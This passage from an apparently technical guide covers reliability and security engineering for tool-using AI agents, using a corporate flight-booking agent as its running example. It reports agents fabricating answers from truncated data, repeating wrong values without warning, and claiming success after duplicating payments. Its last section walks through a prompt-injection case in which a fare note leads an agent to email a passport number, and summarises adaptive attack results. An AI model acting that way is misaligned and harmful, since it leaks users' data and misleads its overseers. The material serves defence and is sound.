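An operator that can fine-tune an open-weight model can also train it on failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into recorded tool-use tasks, then had GPT-5 rewrite each record to show a recovery, such as retrying, reformatting the call, switching tools or stopping. They fine-tuned four models on more than 50,000 of these records. When an error occurs at run time, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 example failures and applies the recovery action stored with it.

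On the researchers' own benchmark, Gemma 3 12B went from recovering from 23.8% of failures to 89.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 21.8% to 79.8%. Without the lookup, the trained Gemma recovered from 61.4% and the trained Llama from 48.6%. The example failures therefore account for a large part of the gain, and an operator can add a similar list to a closed model's prompt without any training. Vuddanti and colleagues don't report testing the complete list on an untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain the list would produce by itself.

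GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training examples and graded the answers, so some of the gain may come from learning the kind of recovery that GPT-5 grades highly. The trained Gemma model also took about 3.2 steps per task instead of 2.1. For an operator using a current frontier model, better error messages are a cheaper first step than training a smaller model to recover.

### Circuit breakers and fallback services

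Backoff controls the retries of one call. A circuit breaker protects against a service that is failing for everyone, by keeping track of recent calls and stopping new ones when too many have failed. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through as usual, and the program counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the program rejects calls immediately without contacting the service.
- Half-open: after a set time, the program lets one or a few test calls through. If they succeed, the breaker closes again, and if they fail, it returns to the open state.

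The breaker should count timeouts and server errors, but not 400 errors, or an agent that sends bad arguments could block a healthy service for everyone else. The threshold has to suit the traffic. A rule such as "open if 40% of calls fail within a minute" is reasonable for thousands of calls, but a company with forty bookings a week may make only two calls in that minute, so a single failure would open the breaker. Three failures in a row would be a better rule there. The test calls should only read data, so that checking whether the payment service has recovered doesn't involve buying a ticket.

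Some libraries have a limited form of circuit breaker. The standard retry mode in AWS's SDKs can stop retrying during an outage, but it never delays the first attempt, so an agent that makes new calls will keep contacting the broken service. A full breaker blocks those calls too. It should return an error that includes when the service may be available again and which alternatives the model can use.

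While the breaker is open, the program can use a fallback service. Zhu and colleagues found that agents did better on tasks where another tool could replace the failed one than on tasks with a single possible path. However, their substitutes were designed to be equivalent, which real services seldom are. A second flight service may quote fares without baggage or use local time where the first used UTC. The operator's program should convert both services' results to the same format, so the model doesn't have to detect the difference.

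Fallbacks are dangerous for actions that may already have happened. An idempotency key works only at the service that received it. If a payment times out and the program sends it to a second provider, that provider has no record of the first attempt and will charge again even if the first charge succeeded. The program has to find out from the first provider whether the payment went through before switching. Fallbacks for reading data don't have this problem, and sometimes an old value is enough. An employee can compare fares using a two-hour-old exchange rate, as long as the program labels it as old and doesn't use it to approve a payment close to the €800 limit.

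### Checkpoints and partial results

The operator's own program can also fail. If it crashes just after sending a payment, it may restart with no record of the request. A checkpoint is a saved record of progress that lets the program continue from where it stopped. For a booking, it should include the chosen fare, the payment's idempotency key, the charge number and whether the confirmation email has been sent. The program must save what it is about to do before each action and the result afterwards, because it can crash between the two.

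*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested such a system by interrupting actions like updating a support ticket. The complete system logged intended actions, gave each a stable key and, after a crash, queried the target service to find out what had happened. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, it produced no duplicates, while three simpler versions each produced 117. Without this query, it still produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place in any of the 100 tests where the crash came after the action.

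For the booking agent, that would mean one charge and an employee who doesn't know whether there is a ticket. Xu's system deliberately didn't resend unfinished actions. Under Li's conditions, resending the payment with the same key would also settle the question, because the service would return the original result. But that works only if the service still has the key, so the operator should also be able to check the charge directly.

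With this protection, the complete system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when writing the evidence failed. A few extra database writes hardly matter for forty bookings a week, but they could matter for an agent that updates thousands of records. Xu ran everything on single machines against a test database, so the results are limited evidence about real services.

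If the agent can't finish, it should still return what it has and state which steps succeeded, which failed and which remain uncertain. For example, it could tell the user, "The ticket is booked. The email service is down, so you haven't received a confirmation." The program should take the facts about payments and bookings from its log, since Li's agents usually reported success even after they had duplicated an action.

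### When the model provider fails

Unless the operator runs the model itself, the model is also a third-party API, and an outage there stops the agent even if every tool works. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* reports at least one or two outages a quarter. Salesforce's Agentforce platform sends a failed request for an OpenAI model to the same model on Microsoft's Azure service. If 40% or more of the requests to OpenAI fail in a 60-second window, a circuit breaker sends all traffic to Azure, then resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Salesforce claims 99.99% availability, or about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, but it sells the product and gives no measurements to support the figure.

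Agentforce switches to another provider even after 401 and 403 errors, which would normally be a reason to stop. This makes sense here because the operator has separate permission to use the second provider, though engineers still need to repair the first connection. When a reply is slow, Agentforce sends a second request and uses whichever answer arrives first. This is usually safe because a model's answer only proposes a tool call, and the program carries out only one of the two proposals. It isn't safe if the provider itself runs tools that change something, since both requests could trigger them.

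Switching to a different model is riskier than switching to another host for the same one. The new model may interpret the tool descriptions differently or take more risks with unclear payments, as the range from 25% to 72% in Li's study suggests. The operator should test the backup model on the same tasks. It should also keep spending limits, idempotency keys and checkpoints in the program, so they stay the same when the model changes.

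Providers can also return damaged answers. AgentChaos, a testing tool, intercepts the connection between an agent and its model and inserts faults. Its 65 fault configurations include server errors, timeouts, empty replies and text cut to 30% of its length. The tests covered five agent systems with four models, mostly on programming and mathematics problems. MapCoder, which passes its work through a fixed series of stages, had the largest average loss, at about 49 percentage points.

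Cut-off replies did more harm than crashes, because the agents' software detected crashes and retried, but passed incomplete text on to the next step. A program can catch many cut-off replies, because model APIs normally report why a reply ended. It should reject any reply that stopped at the length limit, is empty or contains an incomplete tool call. A reply that is complete but wrong shows none of these signs, so it needs different checks.

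The developers conclude that a system's design determines its robustness, and that the systems rank in the same order with all four models. Their figures only partly support this. On one programming benchmark, MapCoder had the largest loss with every model, but a system in which several agents debate had the second-largest loss with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with GPT-5.2. An operator who changes models therefore can't assume that old test results still apply.

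### Which decisions belong in code

The operator's program should make the decisions that follow fixed rules. It is more reliable than a model, and uses less compute, when timing waits, counting attempts, reusing idempotency keys and refusing calls while a circuit breaker is open. The program should also make the final decision on actions that cost money, because no prompt can guarantee that a model trying to finish a task won't decide that a payment "probably failed" and send it again.

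The model is more useful when the response to an error depends on the meaning of the request. It can correct an argument after an unfamiliar error, look for flights from a nearby airport or judge whether an incomplete list of fares is good enough to show the employee. Rules covering all of this would be long and still miss cases. Ray and Goyal argue for keeping budgets and acceptance checks in code, which seems right, but they didn't compare their design with one that leaves those tasks to the model.

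Adding code doesn't always help. Li tested a guard that checked whether an action had already happened before allowing a repeat. It raised the share of fully correct runs for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%. GPT-6 Sol got slightly worse because, after being told that the software would check before any retry, it asked the human operator less often and relied on a check that couldn't detect requests still in progress. Its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%. It would be safer to tell the model that the outcome of the payment is unknown, and to let it retry only if the service accepts the original key.

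## Detecting wrong data that arrives without an error

Retries, circuit breakers and better error messages only help when the service reports an error. If the currency service returns an old rate of 0.84 with status 200 (success), the operator's program has nothing to react to, and the booking agent pays €846 for a ticket it has priced at €790. To prevent this, either the model or the program has to check the value. Models are poor at this. Ordinary code is much better at catching some kinds of wrong data but misses others completely.

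### Why agents overlook wrong values

In a quiet failure, the data has the format the agent expects, but its content is wrong. *RITE* (2026), a study of e-commerce agents, distinguishes several kinds, including near-duplicate items, changed attributes, shifted numbers and stale data. For the booking agent, these could be a flight to Chicago's other airport, a non-refundable fare labelled refundable, a price €100 too low and yesterday's exchange rate.

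In Kraishan's trials, agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of wrong values. The test software created the wrong values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A judge model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at almost the same rate, although these faults call for quite different responses. Agents therefore seem to react much more to the error message than to the content of a reply.

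Some of the 58.8% were probably objections unrelated to the wrong value, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If they did this at the same rate in trials with a wrong value, they recognized about 44% of the wrong values, because (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44. The same correction only lowers the figure for explicit errors from 91% to 88%. The correction is rough, since the faults usually occurred earlier in the task than the calls the judge assessed in fault-free trials, but agents probably notice fewer than half of wrong values.

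Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in ToolMaze, even with a prompt that warned of failures. Without an error message, the average recovery rate fell from 81% to about 28% for transient faults and from 38% to about 18% for permanent ones. Many of the corrupted replies were obviously wrong, such as a negative stock count or a result that contradicted itself.

Agents sometimes notice that a value looks wrong and use it anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) altered what 14 models received from web search, a summarizing sub-agent and a code executor. When the alterations were plausible, the wrong content reached the final answer in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after reading altered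 search results. In their reasoning traces, some agents questioned a result, and in some cases even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. On a subset of the search questions, the frontier models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

### How incomplete data leads to fabrication

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford studied how faults affect an agent's final answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and injected one of nine kinds of fault. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

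Across 2,100 runs with faults, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest share of correct answers (19%) and the highest share of fabricated ones (26%), while DeepSeek-V4 had the highest share of correct answers (68%) and the lowest share of fabricated ones (6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63%) but fabricated answers over three times as often (19%), so an agent's success rate is a poor predictor of what it does when it fails.

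| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data, reported as success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The fault in the table's first row usually removed rows from a result or changed the numbers in a web reply. It had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example because the result had only one row. The 38.3% figure therefore probably understates the danger.

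A second experiment varied only the content of the faulty reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and 16.0% when it said the data were unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the data when it first receives them and builds its answer on them. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

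Truncation is most dangerous when the agent counts, adds or compares, because it can still produce an answer from partial data. In the tasks of Kaynar and colleagues, the agent often had to calculate something, and half of the rows were enough to produce a number. Their results seem to conflict with those of Sethi and colleagues, whose truncated replies produced the fewest false answers of any quiet fault tested (3.5%). But Sethi and colleagues cut off the reply before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing. A booking agent that receives only the first 20 of 60 fares can still name the cheapest of those, and nothing in its answer will show that the other 40 are missing.

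### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then tried to reduce fabrication with a monitor, which combines a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with checks in code. It works like this:

1. Once an error has appeared, the second model reviews every step the agent takes. It can send up to five corrections per run, for example to stop retrying a permanent fault.
2. When the agent submits an answer, code extracts the main values and looks for them in the tool results.
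3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. If the answer should be a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent received. This happens before the monitor rejects a value for not appearing in the results, because a correct total often doesn't appear there.
5. For the remaining answers, the second model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

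A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from the advice in step 1, since the second model is stronger than any of the four agents. Without the check in step 5, the share of correct answers was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%.

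The checks in code were important because a model is a poor judge of answers it can't verify. An early version only asked the second model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

In one of the paper's examples, the monitor misses a truncated read. An agent has to report total revenue, which is $48,750, but the read returns only half of the rows, so the agent adds them up and answers $32,000. Step 1 never begins because no error has appeared, and step 3 doesn't apply because the answer contains a number. In step 4 the code adds up the same rows, gets the same total and accepts the answer. In step 5 the second model also accepts it, because the agent has answered the right question and the model is instructed not to judge the arithmetic.

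The results by fault type confirm this. With incomplete data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without step 5 didn't reduce it (40.7%). In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. Incomplete data accounted for about a third of all fabricated answers without the monitor and nearly half with it.

To catch the error, the monitor would need information from outside the truncated reply. It could ask the database how many rows the table has, or have the database calculate the total itself. If the rows have dates, it could check whether every month is present. It could also compare the total with the accounting system's.

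### Whether reasoning helps

The two studies' results on reasoning seem to conflict. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families in 450 matched pairs of trials. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faults as problems and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, while recovery was about the same. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning step by step before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with incomplete data from 38% to 52%.

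These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Kraishan compared models that have an extra thinking phase with models that could still write down their thoughts before acting. Kraishan's judge also saw only what the agent wrote next, so a model that noticed a fault while thinking and changed course without comment counted as not noticing. That would fit with the reasoning models changing their actions more often. The 9.3 points also cover all four kinds of fault, three of which produced an explicit error, so they are weak evidence about wrong values in particular.

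Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with and without thinking. Thinking made both less likely to adopt a plausible wrong value from any of the three tools. When the wrong value came from the code executor, the larger model's adoption rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2%. Letting an agent reason before it acts therefore seems worthwhile, but it isn't enough, since DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, still fabricated in 27% of its runs with incomplete data.

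### Whether telling the model to check helps

Telling models to be careful with tool output goes back at least to 2024. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, the size of the number or its sign. Most of the models did better when told that the tool could be wrong and that they should check its output. In 2026, similar instructions sometimes worked very well and sometimes not at all.

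| Study | Instruction | Could the model see that something was wrong? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Yes, by doing the arithmetic | GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, went from 46% to 81% correct |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail; consider whether the data make sense | Often, because the reply was absurd or incomplete | With one-time quiet faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks instead of 7%; MiniMax M2.7 stayed at 9% |
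| Sethi and colleagues | State whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering | Yes, because the value was missing or unusable | False answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% |
| Kraishan | After every call, check whether the result is what you expected | Sometimes, from earlier results | Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent a value | Rarely, because the remaining data looked normal | With incomplete data, fabrication went from 38% to 40% |
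| Dip and colleagues | Go through a checklist for each result | No, because the reply was a single plausible count | Wrong answers went from 74.0% to 72.3% |

Kraishan suggests that Sun and colleagues' models had an easier job because they judged one output at a time, while an agent has to notice a problem in the middle of a long task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt also helped several models on ToolMaze's long tasks. The third column explains more of the pattern. An instruction to check works when the model has something to check against, such as its own arithmetic, common sense or an obvious gap in the reply. When the reply gives no hint of the error, the instruction does almost nothing. Kraishan's trials fall in between, but Kraishan tested the instruction only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so another model or wording might have done better.

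Of these methods, Sethi and colleagues' single sentence gives the most benefit for the effort. It improved 92 of 688 answers and made one worse. The operator's program can also read the OK or FAILED label and stop a booking automatically. The sentence is still likely to miss a rate of 0.84.

Stronger instructions can also make a model reject good data. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, and the smaller models rejected many correct results after a warning. Dip and colleagues told three versions of GPT-5.6 to check for consistency themselves. Wrong answers nearly disappeared, but the share of correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92% to 20%.

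### Schema and range checks

Code can compare each reply with what the operator already knows about the service. For the booking agent, the checks might look like this.

| Wrong data | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The price is missing or is a word | Schema check: every required field is present and has the right type | Any number |
| The price is negative, or the flight lands before it takes off | Range and consistency checks | Wrong values within the normal range |
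| The reply contains 20 of 60 fares | Completeness check: compare the number of fares with the reported total | A total that is also wrong |
| The exchange rate is from last month | Freshness limit: reject rates older than an hour | An old rate with a new timestamp |
| The exchange rate is recent but wrong | Comparison with a second source | An error that both sources share |

A schema check takes little effort and stops the most obvious faults before they reach the model. Range checks take more thought. A rule that a dollar must be worth between €0.50 and €1.50 catches a misplaced decimal point but accepts 0.84. A rule that the rate may not differ by more than 3% from yesterday's would reject 0.84, which is almost 7% below yesterday's 0.90, but it would also block bookings on a day when the dollar really moved more than 3%. None of these checks detects instructions hidden in an otherwise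 correct reply.

Writing such rules for dozens of tools is tedious, so Panthi and Abdelfattah (*Outcome Monitors*, 2026) had a program learn them from fault-free replies. The program looks for properties that held in every reply, such as a positive price, a status drawn from a few words, a start date no later than the end date, or a fixed linear relationship between two fields. On difficult ToolMaze tasks, the learned rules caught 79.6% of quiet faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct replies. An earlier version that checked only the schema caught 55% of the faults and wrongly flagged 18% of correct replies.

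False alarms matter because most replies are correct. Suppose 20 in 1,000 replies are wrong. At these rates, the learned rules would catch about 16 of them and raise 14 false alarms, while the schema-only version would catch 11 and raise 176. If false alarms are independent, a booking with twenty correct replies would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm with the learned rules and a 98% chance with the schema-only version. Employees will soon learn to click past a check that interrupts almost every booking, which makes it useless.

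The learned rules do worse on faults that their designers didn't anticipate. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested them on faults written by someone who knew a published list of production incidents but hadn't seen the rules, detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 83% of the faults in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. They are also nearly useless for detecting a count that is merely too high. When Dip and colleagues tested the method on wrong counts, it raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

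### Completeness checks

Dip and colleagues found that public research databases also fail quietly for reasons other than misnamed filters. When they requested more records than a database allows at once, 6 of the 14 databases they could test returned a shorter list with status 200. Three databases ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Including the failures from misnamed filters, 11 of 15 databases failed quietly in at least one way.

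A program can catch a shortened list by comparing the number of records it received with the number it requested and with the total the service reports. If more results are available, it should fetch them or tell the model that the list is incomplete, for example that it contains 20 of 60 fares. The program should make this check before it trims the reply to save space, because trimming can also remove records. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the service. It warns that a limitation at one stage can carry over into later ones unless the agent keeps a record of where the data came from. A note such as "20 of 60 fares" should therefore stay with the data until the final answer.

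An ignored filter is harder to catch, because the list may be complete and still answer the wrong question. If the reply includes the records themselves, the program can check that every fare is refundable. If it contains only a count, Dip and colleagues' SilentGuard, a checking layer in the agent's software, sends two more queries. The count with a condition plus the count without it must equal the total:

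refundable fares + non-refundable fares = all fares

If the service applies the filter, the refundable and non-refundable counts might be 18 and 42, which add up to the unfiltered total of 60. If it ignores the filter, both queries return 60, and the sum is 120. The value-swap check needs fewer queries because it changes only the filter's value. If the two counts are equal, the service has probably ignored the filter. In the reported probes, this check caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names.

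The full version of the checks adds two queries for every condition, and the flight service may limit the number of calls. The checks can also raise false alarms, because the numbers won't add up if some fares aren't marked as either refundable or non-refundable, or if the live total changes between two queries. And they miss errors that are consistent with each other. For example, a server that has lost half of its fares might report 9 refundable, 21 non-refundable and 30 in total, which adds up.

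When the documentation is at fault, an even simpler check prevents most wrong answers. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong parameter names for nine real databases, and the agents reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Rejecting any parameter that wasn't on the service's published list reduced this rate to 21.0%.

### Freshness limits

A freshness limit is the greatest age at which the program accepts a value. The limit depends on how quickly the value changes and what the agent will do with it. An hour might be reasonable for an exchange rate and a few minutes for a fare, while a list of airport codes can be months old.

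To apply the limit, the program needs to know when the value was correct, which may be earlier than when the service sent it. A currency service that reads last month's rate from its database may put today's date on the reply. Web caches can add a header that gives the age of their copy, but that age doesn't account for a value that was already stale inside the service. Operators should choose services that return the time of the underlying data, and treat a reply without it as a failed check when the value affects a payment.

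Without a reliable timestamp, the program can look for indirect signs that data is stale. An exchange rate that stays the same to four decimal places all day is suspicious when markets are open. For fares, the best check is to request a fresh price just before paying and stop if it has changed. Sometimes the change will be legitimate, and the employee then has to approve the new price.

The program, rather than the model, should enforce the limit. When Sethi and colleagues returned outdated information or an unavailable value with status "ok", the model gave a false answer in 18.6% of cases.

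### Comparing two sources

Checking a value against a second source can reveal that it is wrong even when it is recent, complete and plausible. The program has to allow for small differences, because two currency services rarely return exactly the same rate. The tolerance needs to be wide enough to avoid frequent false alarms but narrow enough to catch errors that matter.

It is often better to ask whether the difference would change the decision. Sun and colleagues similarly define a critical tool error as one large enough to make the task's result worse. Suppose one service returns a rate of 0.84 euros per dollar and another returns 0.90. A $700 ticket costs €588 or €630, so the agent can go ahead under the €800 limit either way. A $940 ticket costs €790 or €846, so the agent has to stop until someone finds out which rate is right. The company then only deals with disagreements that affect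 a booking, but the program should log all of them, since repeated differences suggest that one service is broken.

Comparing two sources is much less useful if they get their data from the same place. Suppose each currency service returns a wrong rate 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of cases, and even then their rates will usually differ. If half of each service's errors come from a shared feed, both will return the same wrong rate in about 0.5% of cases, at least fifty times as often. Two flight-search sites may likewise rely on the same reservation system. The operator should ask each provider where its data come from and check the logs for times when both sources were wrong.

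Calling the same service again provides an even weaker second source. This helps if the fault has cleared, but a stale cache will return the same rate again. Asking another model to review the reply has a similar weakness. When Dip and colleagues used a judge model that saw no outside evidence, 71.7% of the agents' answers were still wrong, compared with 74.0% without a judge.

### Warning the model or withholding the value

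When a check fails, the program can pass the value on with a warning or withhold it. Dip and colleagues tested both options on seven open-weight models that had to count records in a catalog whose server returned wrong counts.

| What the program did | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Added a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Added a warning and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
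| Withheld the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the models' stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Letting the models give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but their share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the program withheld the value, no model gave wrong answers more than 4% of the time. Three versions of GPT-5.6 also gave wrong answers only 0.5% of the time when the program withheld the value, compared with 70.2% without protection.

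Panthi and Abdelfattah got better results from warnings. With their warnings, four models completed 28.1% of difficult ToolMaze tasks that contained quiet faults, up from 10.9%. The warnings listed other tools the agent could use, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the list. In Dip and colleagues' catalog, the fault repeated on every call, so the agent usually had no way to get the right count. A warning seems to help mainly when the agent has another way to get the correct data.

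Withholding a value prevents wrong answers but rarely produces right ones. Under faults, agents with SilentGuard mostly said they couldn't determine the count, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, with 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Protection also depends on whether the checks can detect the fault. On six new kinds of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and it withheld many correct counts.

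SilentGuard chooses between the two responses based on how reliable the check is. It withholds the value if the reply breaks a rule that every correct reply must satisfy, such as one about the sum of refundable and non-refundable fares. If the reply breaks only a learned rule, the alarm might be false, so SilentGuard adds a warning and lists other tools. An operator should also consider what the value is for. An employee comparing fares can use a doubtful exchange rate with a warning attached, but the program shouldn't let the agent use that rate to make a payment.

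Having the program correct the value itself is riskier. Dip and colleagues tried this by recalculating a failed count another way. The method worked well on the faults they designed it for, but on the six new kinds it produced 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified.

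## Keeping hostile replies from steering the agent

A reply can pass every check on its data and still do harm, because the model may obey instructions in the text around the data.

### From a fare note to an email

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes that an airline attaches to its fares. A booking might then go like this:

1. The employee asks for a return flight to Chicago, and the agent calls the flight-search tool.
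2. The flight service returns twelve accurate fares. The note on one of them asks whoever handles the booking to email the traveller's passport number to an outside address.
3. The operator's program adds the reply to the model's context, in the same stream of text as the employee's request.
4. The model takes the note for a step in the booking and writes a call to the email tool, with the passport number from the employee's profile.
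5. The program sends the email, because the agent has permission to send email. The agent then books the flight and reports success.

The attacker has no access to the company's email, but the agent does. The employee gets the right ticket and has no reason to look further.

The note doesn't have to contain a command. It could claim that the company's contract fixes the exchange rate at €0.84 to the dollar, and an agent that believes this could buy a ticket over the €800 limit. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines injection by authority instead of wording. Content is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The flight service may set fares but not exchange rates, so the note is an injection. If the currency service returned 0.84, that would be false data rather than an injection, because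 the agent consults that service for exchange rates.

### Attack success and task success

Early tests found agents easy to steer. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put attacks into tool replies in 200 partly completed tasks and tried them on nine models, all now obsolete. Attacks that asked for the user's information succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4o and almost 99% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o still completed 73.1% of its tasks under these attacks, compared with 75.5% without them, so a user would rarely have noticed. Attacks that tried to replace the task succeeded only 26% of the time with GPT-4o but did more visible damage, cutting completion from 78.2% to 49.4%.

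Zhang and colleagues tested five newer models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) on 90 tasks from office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. Each attack is meant to change a detail of an action the agent has to take anyway. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites an invented policy to raise a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. The table shows averages across the five models.

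| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool replies as data | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each reply | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Removes suspected injections from replies | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
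| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | Checks calls against rules that a model writes for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | Allows a call only if the request or apparently harmless content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using it completed almost no tasks. An attack success rate means little without a task completion rate, because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11.1%) and most often against DeepSeek V3.1 (23.2%). *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, found a similar average success rate of 15% to 20% across many models, depending on whether code or a language model judged the result.

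### Attackers who adapt

These benchmarks use attacks written in advance, and newer models do very well on them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall and a 0.0% chance in the scenarios with ordinary tools. Among models from other companies, the lowest success rate for attackers was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

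A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gave 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, although the model's failure rate on the benchmark's coding attacks was 0.3%. Shade had practised on the test scenarios, which Anthropic points out a real attacker usually can't do.

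Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attacked models with a group of 16 cooperating agents. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and together had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon itself resisted this attacker in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash in 1% each.

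Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model. The attacker tried to get the agent to make a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's pulse while booking a tutor. They chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous, as it probably could with a request for a passport number. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on, a weaker version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. Neither test measured whether the agents still completed their ordinary tasks.

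### Training models to ignore instructions in data

As a first defense, developers train the model to rank its sources, so that the operator's and user's instructions take priority over anything in a tool reply. For the booking agent, this would mean using the fare note for facts about the fare and ignoring its request for a passport number.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI teaches models to resist hostile replies by training an attacker and several defenders against each other. The attacker may edit one tool reply or a few files, and earns a reward if it achieves a goal such as stealing data. Each defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task, which discourages it from refusing to read anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train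 GPT-5.6.

In a test modelled on a public competition, the trained attacker succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, which had no defences outside the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, so training protects less well against unfamiliar methods. The attacker also posed as a trusted administrator to get a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

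A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to injection. Shade successfully attacked Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Fable 5.1, in only 7 of the 40 coding scenarios. Operators should therefore compare models on injection tests.

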